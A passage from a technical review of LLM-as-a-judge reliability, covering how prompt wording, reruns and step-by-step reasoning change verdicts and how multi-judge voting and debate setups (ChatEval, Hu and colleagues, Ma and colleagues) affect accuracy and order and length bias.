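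Wording can also change whether a judge gives a usable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to lose 0.158 on relevance, but 33% of its responses were unreadable in one half of the comparison and 12% in the other. Some of the relevance instructions don't require the judge to answer with only a letter, so much of that loss may come from formatting. The result would have been excluded anyway because the model's self-agreement was 0.789.

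### Prompts that change more than the wording

Most other tests change what the judge is asked to do as well as how the request is worded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compares a standard prompt with one that has a different opening and added step-by-step instructions. Two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared answers to ten questions 20 times under each prompt. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Chance could explain about one of those differences, because the paper estimates that a majority of 20 runs matches a majority of 50 about 97% of the time. Chance could explain more of them if the questions were close. Verdicts generally varied more from run to run under the prompt with the added steps.

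Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models with much larger changes to the prompt. In one task, the models marked answers to 600 very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the official answer supplied. The shortest prompt only stated the task. The longest added marking principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 worked examples.

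Changing the level of detail in the instructions altered 2.5% of verdicts on average, and 17.5% on the 47 items where the judges disagreed most. Some of these changes are noise, but the study can't measure how much because it has no identical reruns. As a rough guide, lowering the models' reasoning effort changed 2.0% of verdicts without making them more or less accurate.

Noise can't explain the direction of the changes, though. Across 12,000 verdicts per prompt, the percentages in the paper work out as follows:

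| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 330 | about 76 | 96.6% |
| Longest | about 249 | about 226 | 96.0% |

The longer prompt made judges much stricter but barely changed their accuracy. It told them to check the reasoning behind a correct final answer and to reject the whole response if they found one critical error. Under that rule, some of the 226 rejections may be correct. Because the longer prompt changed what the judges were asked to do, its effect differs from that of replacing a word with a synonym.

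On another task, rating how toxic a sentence is, a more detailed prompt reduced the average distance from human ratings from 0.68 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. The prompt made almost no difference to ratings of how positive or negative a sentence is, on which people agree more.

An instruction meant to remove a bias can also introduce one. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, describes a prompt warning against bias that led a model to choose option A only 26.6% of the time, when its choices had been more balanced before. The same warning had different effects when the options were labelled differently. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* reports that no prompt for marking student essays worked best for every model, and that the worst did worse than a naive baseline. A prompt that works well with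 one judge therefore needs testing again when the judge changes.

### GPT-4.1 under eight sets of instructions

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured reruns and changed instructions on the same material. GPT-4.1 compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, at temperature zero and with the model version fixed. The eight sets of instructions combined three choices:

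- The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own or a list that put accuracy first.
- The judge either reasoned before its verdict or printed only a label.
- The prompt either described the task as coding assistance or gave no description.

Yorke ran the default setup (Arena-Hard's criteria, reasoning and no description) three times and the others twice. Yorke gave the judge each pair in both orders and converted its five possible labels to scores from −2 to 2. An average score above zero across the two orders counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, below zero as a loss and exactly zero as a tie.

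| Criteria | Output | Coding description | Changed on an identical rerun | Ties | Different from the default | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | Reasoning | No | 21.2% | 18.5% | default | default |
| Arena-Hard | Reasoning | Yes | 17.7% | 18.2% | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | Reasoning | No | 19.3% | 21.1% | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Accuracy first | Reasoning | Yes | 19.3% | 19.3% | 28.2% | 7.9 points |
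| Arena-Hard | Label only | No | 5.6% | 43.5% | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
| Arena-Hard | Label only | Yes | 7.0% | 41.0% | 37.7% | 23.6 points |
| Accuracy first | Label only | No | 2.0% | 52.7% | 46.6% | 35.0 points |
| Accuracy first | Label only | Yes | 3.4% | 50.6% | 44.3% | 32.0 points |

The excess is the share of outcomes that differ from the default, minus the average rerun figure of the two setups.

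About a fifth of the outcomes changed when Yorke reran the default setup. The overall score moved by only about one point out of 100, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Feng and colleagues tried several prompts on one small Qwen model and found that its overall consistency scores hardly moved, but many individual verdicts could likewise have changed without affecting those scores much.

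One programming question came with three worked examples, so the answers could be checked. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three, yet in a May 2026 trial the judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win under the default instructions. Under the accuracy-first instructions, the judge picked o3-mini's program. But it also picked o3-mini's program when Yorke ran the default instructions again in August, so it is hard to attribute the better verdict to the new criteria.

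The coding description had a small effect, mostly on the prompts it described incorrectly. The excess was 5.5 points on the maths questions, which made up nearly half of the prompts. It was 2.2 points on the coding prompts, where the true excess could be zero.

### What the extra ties mean

Under Arena-Hard's criteria, asking the judge to output only a label raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. Yorke interprets this as the judge calling far more ties, but the published figures can't confirm it. A score that averages zero across the two answer orders can mean that the judge called a tie both times, or that it preferred the same slot equally strongly both times, scoring +1 in one order and −1 in the other. Yorke's tables don't separate these cases, but readers could count them in the released logs.

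The distinction also affects the rerun figures. A judge that firmly prefers one slot will contradict itself in the same way every time the order is swapped, so every rerun will record the same "tie". Norman and colleagues found this behavior in Qwen 3 8B, and Villuri and colleagues saw a similar preference in small Qwen models forced to decide immediately. GPT-4.1 is a much stronger judge and may not behave this way. Until someone checks, the low rerun figures for label-only output aren't evidence that label-only verdicts are better.

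The label-only prompt omits more than the request for an explanation. It also drops the default prompt's instructions for the judge to write its own answer first, compare both answers with it and correct any mistakes, along with a sentence about asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous. The 28.2-point excess therefore measures the combined effect of all these omissions.

The accuracy-first prompts make a cleaner comparison because neither version asks for a reference answer, and apart from the request for analysis, the label-only version drops only a sentence restating that helpfulness and safety are secondary. The gap in repeatability is even wider for these prompts. Reruns changed 19.3% of outcomes with reasoning and 2.0% without, and ties rose from 21.1% to 52.7%. The reasoning itself therefore seems to cause most of the difference.

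A likely reason is that a long explanation gives small numerical differences on the provider's servers more chances to change the verdict. A label-only verdict can flip only if two labels are almost equally probable, whereas an explanation can change at any word where two continuations are, and everything after that word may then differ. If the chance of this were one in a thousand per token, a 500-token explanation would diverge from the earlier one about 39% of the time. Many diverging explanations would still reach the same verdict, but some would not when the pair is close. In the default setup, reruns changed 43% of the outcomes that had been exact ties and only about 5% of those with a clear winner.

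The answers of GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini were also unusually hard to rank, because Yorke chose two models that were nearly even in a published comparison. Each outcome combines two calls, which gives it more chances to change. Ayyagari's much lower rerun figures may be more typical of judges that fill in a verdict field, and Yorke suggests that output format could explain much of the gap between the two studies.

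### Whether reasoning makes wording matter less

A judge that reasons through two answers in detail might be less affected by whether the prompt said "better" or "of higher quality", but none of these studies tests that directly.

JudgeSense comes closest in design, but it tells judges to return only a label, and the researchers turned off reasoning wherever the provider allowed it. They don't compare reasoning models with others, though their judges include Mistral Small, which lost 0.126 on coherence, and Magistral Small, the same company's reasoning model, which lost 0.124. Because reasoning was turned off where possible, the similarity of these losses is weak evidence about the effect of a reasoning trace.

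Yorke's table compares each setup only with the default, so it doesn't show how much new criteria change the verdicts of a judge that gives only labels. The tie rates provide a minimum. Between the two label-only setups without a coding description, ties rose from 43.5% to 52.7% when the criteria changed, so at least 9.2% of outcomes changed. Rerunning those two setups changed 3.8% of outcomes on average, which leaves an excess of at least 5.4 points. With reasoning, the excess from changing the criteria was 6.7 points. The label-only excess could be much higher than its minimum, so reasoning may have reduced sensitivity to the criteria or made no difference. Noise may also have hidden part of the effect in the reasoning setups, as it did for DeepSeek.

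Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that models reacted similarly to prompt detail at low and medium reasoning effort. This is only weak evidence that reasoning does not protect against prompt-induced bias, because the models reasoned in both conditions.

There is better evidence that reasoning adds run-to-run variation, at least on close comparisons. Yorke's result is large and holds under both sets of criteria, though it comes from one judge and one pair of models. The result for the step-by-step prompt in *The Coin Flip Judge?* also suggests this. However, reasoning made Qwen 3 4B steadier when Jayarao and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to its prompts. Many of the pairs it judged had a correct answer that different explanations could all reach, which is less likely with two similar answers to an open question.

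A small experiment could settle the question by running the JudgeSense instructions on one judge with reasoning on and then off, twice for each wording. Until then, a team that adds reasoning to make its judge less sensitive to phrasing is relying on an untested benefit, and should rerun its prompts to see how much variation the reasoning has added.

Combining several judges is another possible remedy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the ratings of three different models and compared the results with human ratings. When the models shared a prompt and a scale, the average error in the overall rating fell by 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. When the prompts and scales could also vary, it fell by 37% and 35%. Groups that used one model with three levels of prompt detail improved less than groups of different models. This suggests that a panel can reduce the effect of any one model's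 or prompt's quirks. But the researchers didn't test whether a panel's verdicts stay the same when its instructions are reworded, and none of these studies tests judges that debate under reworded instructions.

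## How a debate between judges is run

Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged ratings that several models had produced separately. In a debate, each judge also reads the other judges' verdicts and reasons, and may revise its own verdict before a script combines them. A typical debate runs as follows:

1. Several judge instances receive the same question and answers. Each writes its reasons and a verdict without seeing the others' output.
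2. A script copies these reasons and verdicts into every instance's next prompt.
3. Each instance judges the answers again, and keeps or changes its verdict.
4. The script checks a stopping rule, such as unanimity or a maximum number of rounds. If the debate has not met the rule, steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. The script turns the latest verdicts into one by taking a majority vote, averaging the scores or using the verdict of one named judge.

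The only information an instance has about the other verdicts is the text that the script pastes into its prompt. In the notation for a single judge, the second-round prompt is P plus the reasons and verdicts from the first round. P, including the order of the answers and the wording of the instructions, stays in the prompt throughout the debate.

### Design choices

The table compares an early debate system, *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), with designs from three later papers: *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

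| Design | Instances | Roles | Rounds | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (default) | 2 | Different personas | Each speaks twice | Majority vote or average score |
| Hu and colleagues | 7 | None | First verdicts, then up to 10 rounds | Majority vote |
| Ma and colleagues | 2 | Judge and critic | First verdict, then 3 rounds | The judge's verdict |
| Song and colleagues | 2 | Strict and lenient | First verdicts, then 4 rounds | Average score |

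Copies of one model need some variety, because identical prompts at temperature zero produce nearly identical first verdicts. Hu and colleagues give their seven copies the same prompt but sample at temperature 1.0, while Chan and colleagues keep the temperature at zero and vary the roles. Using different models also adds variety, though a weaker model's arguments could then lead a stronger one to abandon a correct verdict.

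A role can set what an instance looks for or which side it takes. Ma and colleagues' critic reads and criticises the judge's verdict, under instructions that encourage a different one. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), each debater defends an assigned answer, and a separate judge reads only their public arguments. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) has a critic and a defender argue under a shared rubric before a final judge reads the transcript.

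If the instances answer in turn, the second reads the first one's verdict before forming its own, so their initial verdicts are not independent. Having them all answer at once avoids this. Some designs also limit which responses each instance reads. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares debates in which every instance reads all the others' responses, debates in which each reads only some of them, and a version in which a central instance merges the responses. Because an instance may simply move towards the scores it sees, designers can also share only the reasons, as Song and colleagues did in one version.

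Extra rounds add model calls and lengthen the prompts. A debate can stop at a fixed round limit, when the judges all agree, or according to a statistical rule. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, which ends the debate once the accumulated evidence crosses a preset threshold.

### Panels and meta-judges

A panel that only votes goes straight from step 1 to step 5, so its members cannot point out each other's mistakes or talk each other out of correct verdicts. A meta-judge is a separate model that reads the judges' independent verdicts, which the judges never revise. In the two forms that Ma and colleagues test, it either selects one of those verdicts or writes its own.

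A debate among seven instances might beat a single judge only because it collects seven verdicts. To find out whether the discussion helped, researchers have to compare the debate's result with a vote based on the verdicts the same seven instances gave before the discussion.

### ChatEval

Chan and colleagues modelled ChatEval on human evaluation, where several annotators often work together. Each instance received the question, both answers, the discussion so far and a description of its role: General Public, Critic, News Author, Psychologist or Scientist. Chan and colleagues adapted these roles from earlier work on judging summaries, and some fit chatbot answers badly. The News Author, for example, has to check consistency with "the original article".

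The model instances communicated in one of three ways. In the first, they took turns, and each read everything the earlier ones had written. In the second, they all wrote at once and then read each other's responses. The third added another model that summarised each round, and the instances read only the summary. They did not have to reach a consensus.

The main test used the same 80 questions and pairs of answers as Wang, Li and colleagues' work on explaining before scoring. These are the accuracies against human labels:

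| Method | ChatGPT as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| Averaging three explanations in each order, without debate | 58.7% | 62.5% |
| Two debaters with different roles | 60.0% | 63.8% |
| Two debaters with the same role | 53.8% | not tested |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced both judges. They were also weak evidence at the time, because debate gained five questions out of 80 for ChatGPT and two for GPT-4, and beat Wang, Li and colleagues' method (second row) by only about one question.

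When both debaters had the same role description, ChatGPT was exactly as accurate as a single judge. Chan and colleagues conclude that different roles are essential. The temperature of zero may have contributed, because it made two copies with the same role less likely to disagree. Different roles might matter less when random sampling makes the copies' answers vary.

With three debaters, speaking one by one gave 60% accuracy and both simultaneous schemes gave 55%. In a separate test of the number of roles, three debaters speaking one by one reached 62.5%, perhaps because their roles were different. This 2.5-point difference between similar setups is as large as GPT-4's gain from debate. Accuracy fell with five roles, and longer discussions did not clearly improve it.

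The second test used 60 conversations from Topical-Chat, with six systems each responding to every conversation. The average rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings rose from 0.658 with a single judge to 0.684 with debate. The paper's headline gain of 16.3% is much larger because it compares debate with G-EVAL, the earlier method that used written evaluation steps. Compared with a single judge, debate raised the correlation for naturalness from 0.532 to 0.630 but lowered it for groundedness from 0.774 to 0.722.

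In a sample debate over two answers about dealing with stress, an instance named Alice preferred the second because it was more detailed. Bob asked whether the shorter answer might be more useful, and Carol considered them equally good. The debate ended in a tie, which matched the human label. An exchange like this could reduce verbosity bias by making the judges ask whether the extra detail is useful. But the researchers chose the example, and their tests measured agreement with people, not bias.

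### When several judges should beat one

Suppose three judges are each right on 70% of items and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With seven such judges, this rises to 87.4%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. But if the judges all err on the same items, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many judges vote.

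A biased prompt pushes a panel towards the second case because every judge reads the same prompt. Suppose the prompt favours the answer shown first, and the better answer comes first on half the items. In this made-up example, a single judge is right 70% of the time on average in every row, but the bias gets stronger from one row to the next. The judges' errors are otherwise independent.

| Single judge, better answer first | Single judge, better answer second | Vote of three, better answer first | Vote of three, better answer second | Vote of three, average |
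|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 85% | 55% | 93.9% | 57.5% | 75.7% |
| 95% | 45% | 99.3% | 42.5% | 70.9% |
| 100% | 40% | 100% | 35.2% | 67.6% |

As the bias grows, the benefit of voting disappears. The vote is also more biased than a single judge. In the third row, the gap in accuracy between the two positions is 50 points for a single judge and about 57 for the vote. If the bias alone decides the verdict on 30% of items, and always wrongly, all the judges fail on the same items and the vote stays at 70% accuracy.

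If some judges saw the answers in reverse order, position bias would push them in the opposite direction from the other judges. Reversing the order does not work against padding or a misleading instruction, which push every judge in the same direction.

Judges share many errors even without a deliberately biased prompt. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using items with 100 human labels each. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

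n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ̄ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Its majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one. Independent errors would have given about 94%.

On RewardBench, the same nine judges were worth 1.99 votes, and all of them leaned towards answer A even though they were told to avoid position bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on the sentence task raised the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456, so reasoning may make a panel less useful by leading its members to the same mistakes.

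Copies of one model are probably even less independent than different models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

### Hu and colleagues' model of debate

Voting cannot correct a mistake that most judges make, but a debate could, if one judge spots the mistake and persuades the others. In Hu and colleagues' formal model of this idea, each judge interprets the task through a "latent concept", θ, and one of the possible concepts, θ*, is the true one. For example, θ* might be "choose the more accurate answer", and a false concept θ′ might be "choose the more detailed answer".

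In each round, a judge reads the task x and the previous responses z₁ to zₙ, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Leaving out the terms for differences between judges, the odds of the true concept against the false one are

P(θ* | x, Z) / P(θ′ | x, Z) = [P(θ*) / P(θ′)] × [P(x | θ*) / P(x | θ′)] × Πⱼ [P(zⱼ | θ*) / P(zⱼ | θ′)]

The first factor is the judge's initial odds, the second compares how well the task fits each concept, and the last is the product of the evidence from every response. If each of seven responses fits θ* 1.5 times as well as θ′, together they multiply the odds by 1.5⁷, or about 17.

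Hu and colleagues state two theorems. The first is that judges are more likely to be right after reading a set of responses in which at least one fits the true concept best than after reading a set with no such response. The second is that the verdict after a debate is more likely to be right than a majority vote on the first verdicts. The proofs rely on these assumptions:

- Judges are more likely to be right under the true concept than under any other.
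- The task is more probable under the true concept than under any other.
- No judge rules out a concept in advance.
- The responses are independent of one another once the concept is fixed, and earlier responses influence a judge only through its beliefs about the concept.
- At least one first response fits the true concept best.

Even with these assumptions, the first theorem does not hold for every pair of sets. Suppose one response multiplies the odds of θ* by 3, and each of the other six multiplies them by 2/3. Together they multiply the odds by 3 × (2/3)⁶, or about 0.26, so the set moves the judge away from the truth even though it contains a helpful response. Seven uninformative responses would have left the odds unchanged. The proof works only if the other responses are the same in both sets.

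The second theorem has a bigger problem. Its proof relies on the first majority vote being at most as accurate as an average judge plus an error term, which the paper treats as negligible for large panels. But with three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, that term has to be at least 8.4 points. With seven it is 17.4, and it keeps growing as more judges join. So the proof shows at most that debate beats the average first verdict. For it to show that debate also beats a vote, voting must add almost no accuracy, as happens when the judges make the same mistakes.

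Choi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion with a model in which judges count verdicts instead of weighing reasons. A judge's belief in the correct answer is p = a / (a + b), and each verdict it reads adds 1 to a if it is correct and to b if it is not. If each of the N verdicts is correct with probability p, the judge's expected new belief is

(a + Np) / (a + b + N) = p

because a = p(a + b). A debate may move a judge towards or away from the right answer on a particular item, but these changes cancel out on average.

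Another experiment compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, mostly questions with known answers. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% when they voted and 73.8% after two rounds of debate. On the only benchmark about which response people prefer, debate did slightly better, at 49.7% against 48.7%, but both figures are close to chance.

Under Hu and colleagues' assumptions, correct reasons are more persuasive than incorrect ones, while Choi and colleagues' model leaves out the content of the reasons.

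### The stopping rule

Hu and colleagues end the debate on an item when all the judges agree. They also have a rule for deciding when further rounds have stopped changing the results across a whole dataset. After each round, it counts how many of the k judges are right on each item and describes these counts, S, with a mixture of two distributions:

S ~ w · BB(k, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) · BB(k, α₂, β₂)

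BB is the beta-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in k attempts when the chance of success varies from item to item. The weight w sets the share of the first component. Two components suit these debates because after two rounds the judges were usually all correct or all wrong.

The fitted values give an estimated distribution of the judges' chance of being right. The stopping rule compares this distribution with the previous round's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. The debate stops when this gap stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

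The rule stopped debates after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than with the full ten. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a simpler limit of three rounds gave accuracy within 0.6 points of that of the statistical rule, which took four to eight rounds.

Applying the rule also requires knowing which judges are right, so it works only on labelled comparisons. A team could use it on a labelled sample to set a limit on the number of rounds, then apply that limit to unlabelled comparisons.

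### Accuracy against a majority vote

Hu and colleagues tested debate on six datasets, using seven copies of one model each time. These are the accuracies on LLMBar and JudgeBench, in percent:

| Model | LLMBar, single | LLMBar, vote | LLMBar, debate | JudgeBench, single | JudgeBench, vote | JudgeBench, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 56.7 |
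| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.6 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 58.3 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 60.3 | 62.6 | 58.0 | 60.8 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.7 | 77.8 | 81.8 | 63.7 | 66.1 | 68.1 |

Debate beat the vote in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, tied in one and lost in six. The average gain was only 0.3 points, because some of the losses were large. When judging whether statements about sport were plausible, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.8% with a vote and 74.0% after debate. LLMBar was the only dataset on which debate helped every model.

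The format also made a difference. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash, Hu and colleagues tried an adversarial version in which debaters argued for opposing sides and a judge decided. It did worse than a single judge on four of five datasets, including LLMBar, where it scored 73.9%. They suggest this format gives the wrong answer an equal chance to persuade the judge.

### The assumptions under a biased prompt

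On LLMBar, the errors of the seven Gemini copies were far from independent. If seven judges were each right 76.7% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. The vote among the Gemini copies was right only 77.8% of the time, so they must have made most of their mistakes on the same items. Those items may simply have been hard, so this doesn't prove that the copies shared a bias.

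A biased prompt makes the model's assumptions harder to satisfy. One of these assumptions is that the task fits the true concept best. If the prompt falsely claims that 90% of people prefer the worse answer, the text of the task supports a false concept instead.

The claim may also prevent any judge from starting with the correct reasoning. Seven judges that were each right 70% of the time would all be wrong on only 0.02% of items if their errors were independent, but on 30% if they made the same mistakes. In those cases, no judge's verdict would give the others a reason to reconsider.

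The responses are no longer independent either, because the false claim influences all of them. Seven responses that repeat the same mistake may contain no more evidence than one, but the formula still multiplies the evidence from each. Evidence that should favour the false concept by 1.5 to 1 then favours it by about 17 to 1.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that judges may not be independent when they share strong biases. Their experiments do not test how much this matters, because they measure accuracy without altering the prompts to introduce a bias. If a bias affects only some of the copies, the unaffected ones could still persuade them to change their verdicts. Ma and colleagues gave every judge the same altered prompt and found that debate made verdicts less consistent.

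## What debate does to order and length bias

Ma and colleagues ran the most direct test of debate as a remedy. They measured how often a judge's verdict stayed the same when the prompt was altered, both when the judge worked alone and after each round of argument with a critic. Debate lowered consistency for every pair of models they tried. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from stronger bias and how much from the judge changing its verdicts when criticized.

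### One judge and one critic

The judge scores both answers from 1 to 10. The higher score wins, and equal scores are a tie. The critic gives its own scores along with its objections, but only the judge's latest scores determine the verdict. Every debate runs for three rounds, even if the two models already agree.

The critic's prompt demanded at least two critical points about each evaluation, one on the reasoning and one on the scores, whether or not the judge was right. Ma and colleagues had strengthened this instruction because smaller models did not criticise reliably. In one published debate, about two programs for sorting a list of words, the judge opened with scores of 8 and 4. The critic gave 7 and 3, the judge adopted those scores, and the critic then lowered them to 5 and 2. The first program stayed ahead throughout, so the debate concerned the scores more than the winner. Song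 and colleagues also found a downward pull on scores in their debates. With the two programs in the opposite order, the debate about the sorting programs ended in a different verdict.

The four models were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and R1-Qwen, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. They formed nine judge-critic pairings, including four in which a model debated itself. Each pairing judged 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and the 439 preference pairs from CALM's position test.

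Every debate ran once on the original prompt and once on each of four altered prompts. The four changes were swapping the answers, padding the second answer, adding a claim that most people prefer one answer, and telling the models to reason through the task first. Both the judge and the critic saw the altered prompt.

### The drop after one round

These are the consistency rates on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Critic | Order, alone | Order, round 1 | Order, round 3 | Length, alone | Length, round 1 | Length, round 3 |
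|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.717 | 0.746 | 0.687 | 0.704 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.720 | 0.665 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.814 | 0.765 | 0.775 | 0.720 | 0.646 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.637 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.744 | 0.765 | 0.716 | 0.681 | 0.712 |
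| R1-Qwen | R1-Qwen | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.736 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| R1-Qwen | GPT-4o-mini | 0.772 | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.736 | 0.606 | 0.610 |
| R1-Qwen | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.736 | 0.660 | 0.658 |
| R1-Qwen | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.617 | 0.736 | 0.640 | 0.644 |

The results on CALM's pairs look similar. When DeepSeek-V3 debated itself, for example, its consistency on order fell from 0.809 to 0.665. Across both datasets and all four alterations, consistency was lower after one round of debate than for the same judge alone in all 72 comparisons. The average drop was 9.4 percentage points for order and 8.4 for length. After the third round, consistency was still 9.1 points below the starting level for order and 8.2 for length.

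Ma and colleagues conclude that the debate format causes the problem, not particular models. The format does seem to do some harm with any pairing, but how much depends heavily on the critic. With R1-Qwen as the judge, a Llama critic lowered order consistency on MT-Bench by 1.8 points, or about 9 pairs, which could be chance. A DeepSeek-V3 critic lowered it by 17.8 points, or about 85 pairs. On CALM's pairs, the drops were 2.6 points with Llama and 14.2 with DeepSeek-V3.

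DeepSeek-V3 was the most consistent of the four models on the MT-Bench order test when it judged alone, yet as a critic it worsened the judge's results the most. The judge therefore doesn't seem to have picked up the critic's own bias. DeepSeek-V3's critiques may simply have been more effective at getting the judge to change its verdicts. Counting how often the judge changed its verdict after each model's critique would test that.

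### How much of the drop could be noise

Ma and colleagues did not run the same debate twice on an unaltered prompt, so their figures don't separate a response to the alteration from ordinary unsteadiness. A simple model gives an idea of how much unsteadiness it would take. Suppose every verdict is either A or B, and the debate reverses each one with probability c, regardless of the alteration. If the judge alone has a consistency rate R, then after the debate

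consistency = R − 2c(1 − c)(2R − 1)

For DeepSeek-V3 debating itself, R is 0.821 for order bias on MT-Bench. If 9% of verdicts are reversed at random (c = 0.09), the predicted value is 0.716, and the observed value is 0.715. Random reversals could therefore account for the whole drop without any increase in position bias.

The same calculation works for the averages over all nine pairings and both datasets:

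| Alteration | Consistency, judge alone | Drop after round 1 | Random reversals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 0.781 | 9.4 points | 9.2% |
| Second answer padded | 0.741 | 8.4 points | 9.7% |
| Majority claim added | 0.732 | 4.4 points | 5.0% |
| Instruction to reason first | 0.831 | 11.1 points | 9.2% |

Nearly the same amount of noise would account for three of the four drops. Swapping two answers, padding one of them and asking for more reasoning are very different changes, so if debate had strengthened a separate bias in each case, the amounts would probably differ more. A general loss of consistency would explain the similarity more easily. The fourth drop, under the majority claim, doesn't fit this pattern. The claim may have made verdicts more consistent by pulling the judge and the critic in the same direction, or debate may have made judges slightly less likely to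 defer to the majority.

The model leaves out ties, and "random" should be read with care. These debates ran at a temperature of 0.01, so an identical rerun might have repeated most of them almost word for word. But any change to the prompt, even a harmless one, can lead the critic to write different objections, which may reverse a close verdict. A useful control would rerun the prompt both unchanged and with an irrelevant sentence added. Distinguishing noise from bias matters in practice because taking several votes reduces noise but doesn't remove a shared bias.

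*Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) shows why the rerun is worth doing. Models chose between rival solutions to competition maths problems, then chose again. When the solutions came in reverse order, wrong choices changed more often than right ones, by 34.3 points. When the prompt was unchanged, the gap was 32.5 points, so reversing the order exposed unreliable choices only slightly better than asking again.

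### Consistency and accuracy under criticism

A judge can become less consistent while its verdicts become more accurate. Suppose a judge picks the wrong answer on ten pairs in both orders, which makes it perfectly consistent on them. If a critic then corrects it on five of those pairs, but only in one order, the judge gives five more correct verdicts and is consistent on only five of the ten pairs.

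Pressure can make models abandon wrong choices more often than right ones. In another test, Lee and colleagues showed each model its chosen answer once and the strongest competitor twice, which put the chosen answer in the minority. The models abandoned 59.8% of their wrong choices and 19.1% of their right ones. It is unclear whether a critic's objections would be as selective. Ma and colleagues report consistency but not accuracy, although CALM's pairs come with human labels that would have let them calculate accuracy too.

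The length results also don't show which way the verdicts moved, because consistency falls equally whether a verdict moves towards the padded answer or away from it. In the example debate that Ma and colleagues publish for the length test, neither the judge nor the critic favours the padded answer. Padding therefore changed more of DeepSeek-V3's verdicts after a debate (consistency fell from 0.746 to 0.687), but the debaters may not have favoured longer answers more. A signed score, like the one Soumik used for single judges, would show the direction.

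### A second test of order

Feng and colleagues tested debate on far more pairs, using ChatEval with three roles (Critic, Psychologist and Scientist) and two Qwen3 models. Six answers to each of 650 questions gave them 9,750 pairs. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the verdict changed when the answers swapped places.

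| Model | Set | Verdict only | Reasoning, then verdict | ChatEval debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Easy | 12.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard | 38.6 | 38.8 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Easy | 18.0 | 16.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Hard | 64.9 | 41.3 | 51.8 |

Debate did worse in all four cases than a single judge that reasons before giving its verdict. That judge is a fairer baseline than the verdict-only judge the paper uses, because debaters also write out their reasons. Compared with the verdict-only judge, debate helped only once, for the larger model on the hard set. Debate still did worse than a judge without debate when it was shortened to one round, when a member of the general public replaced the Psychologist, or when the debaters wrote simultaneously.

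One of the three roles in these debates was a Critic, but it wasn't told to disagree with one particular judge. The harm therefore isn't limited to the two-model format that Ma and colleagues used.

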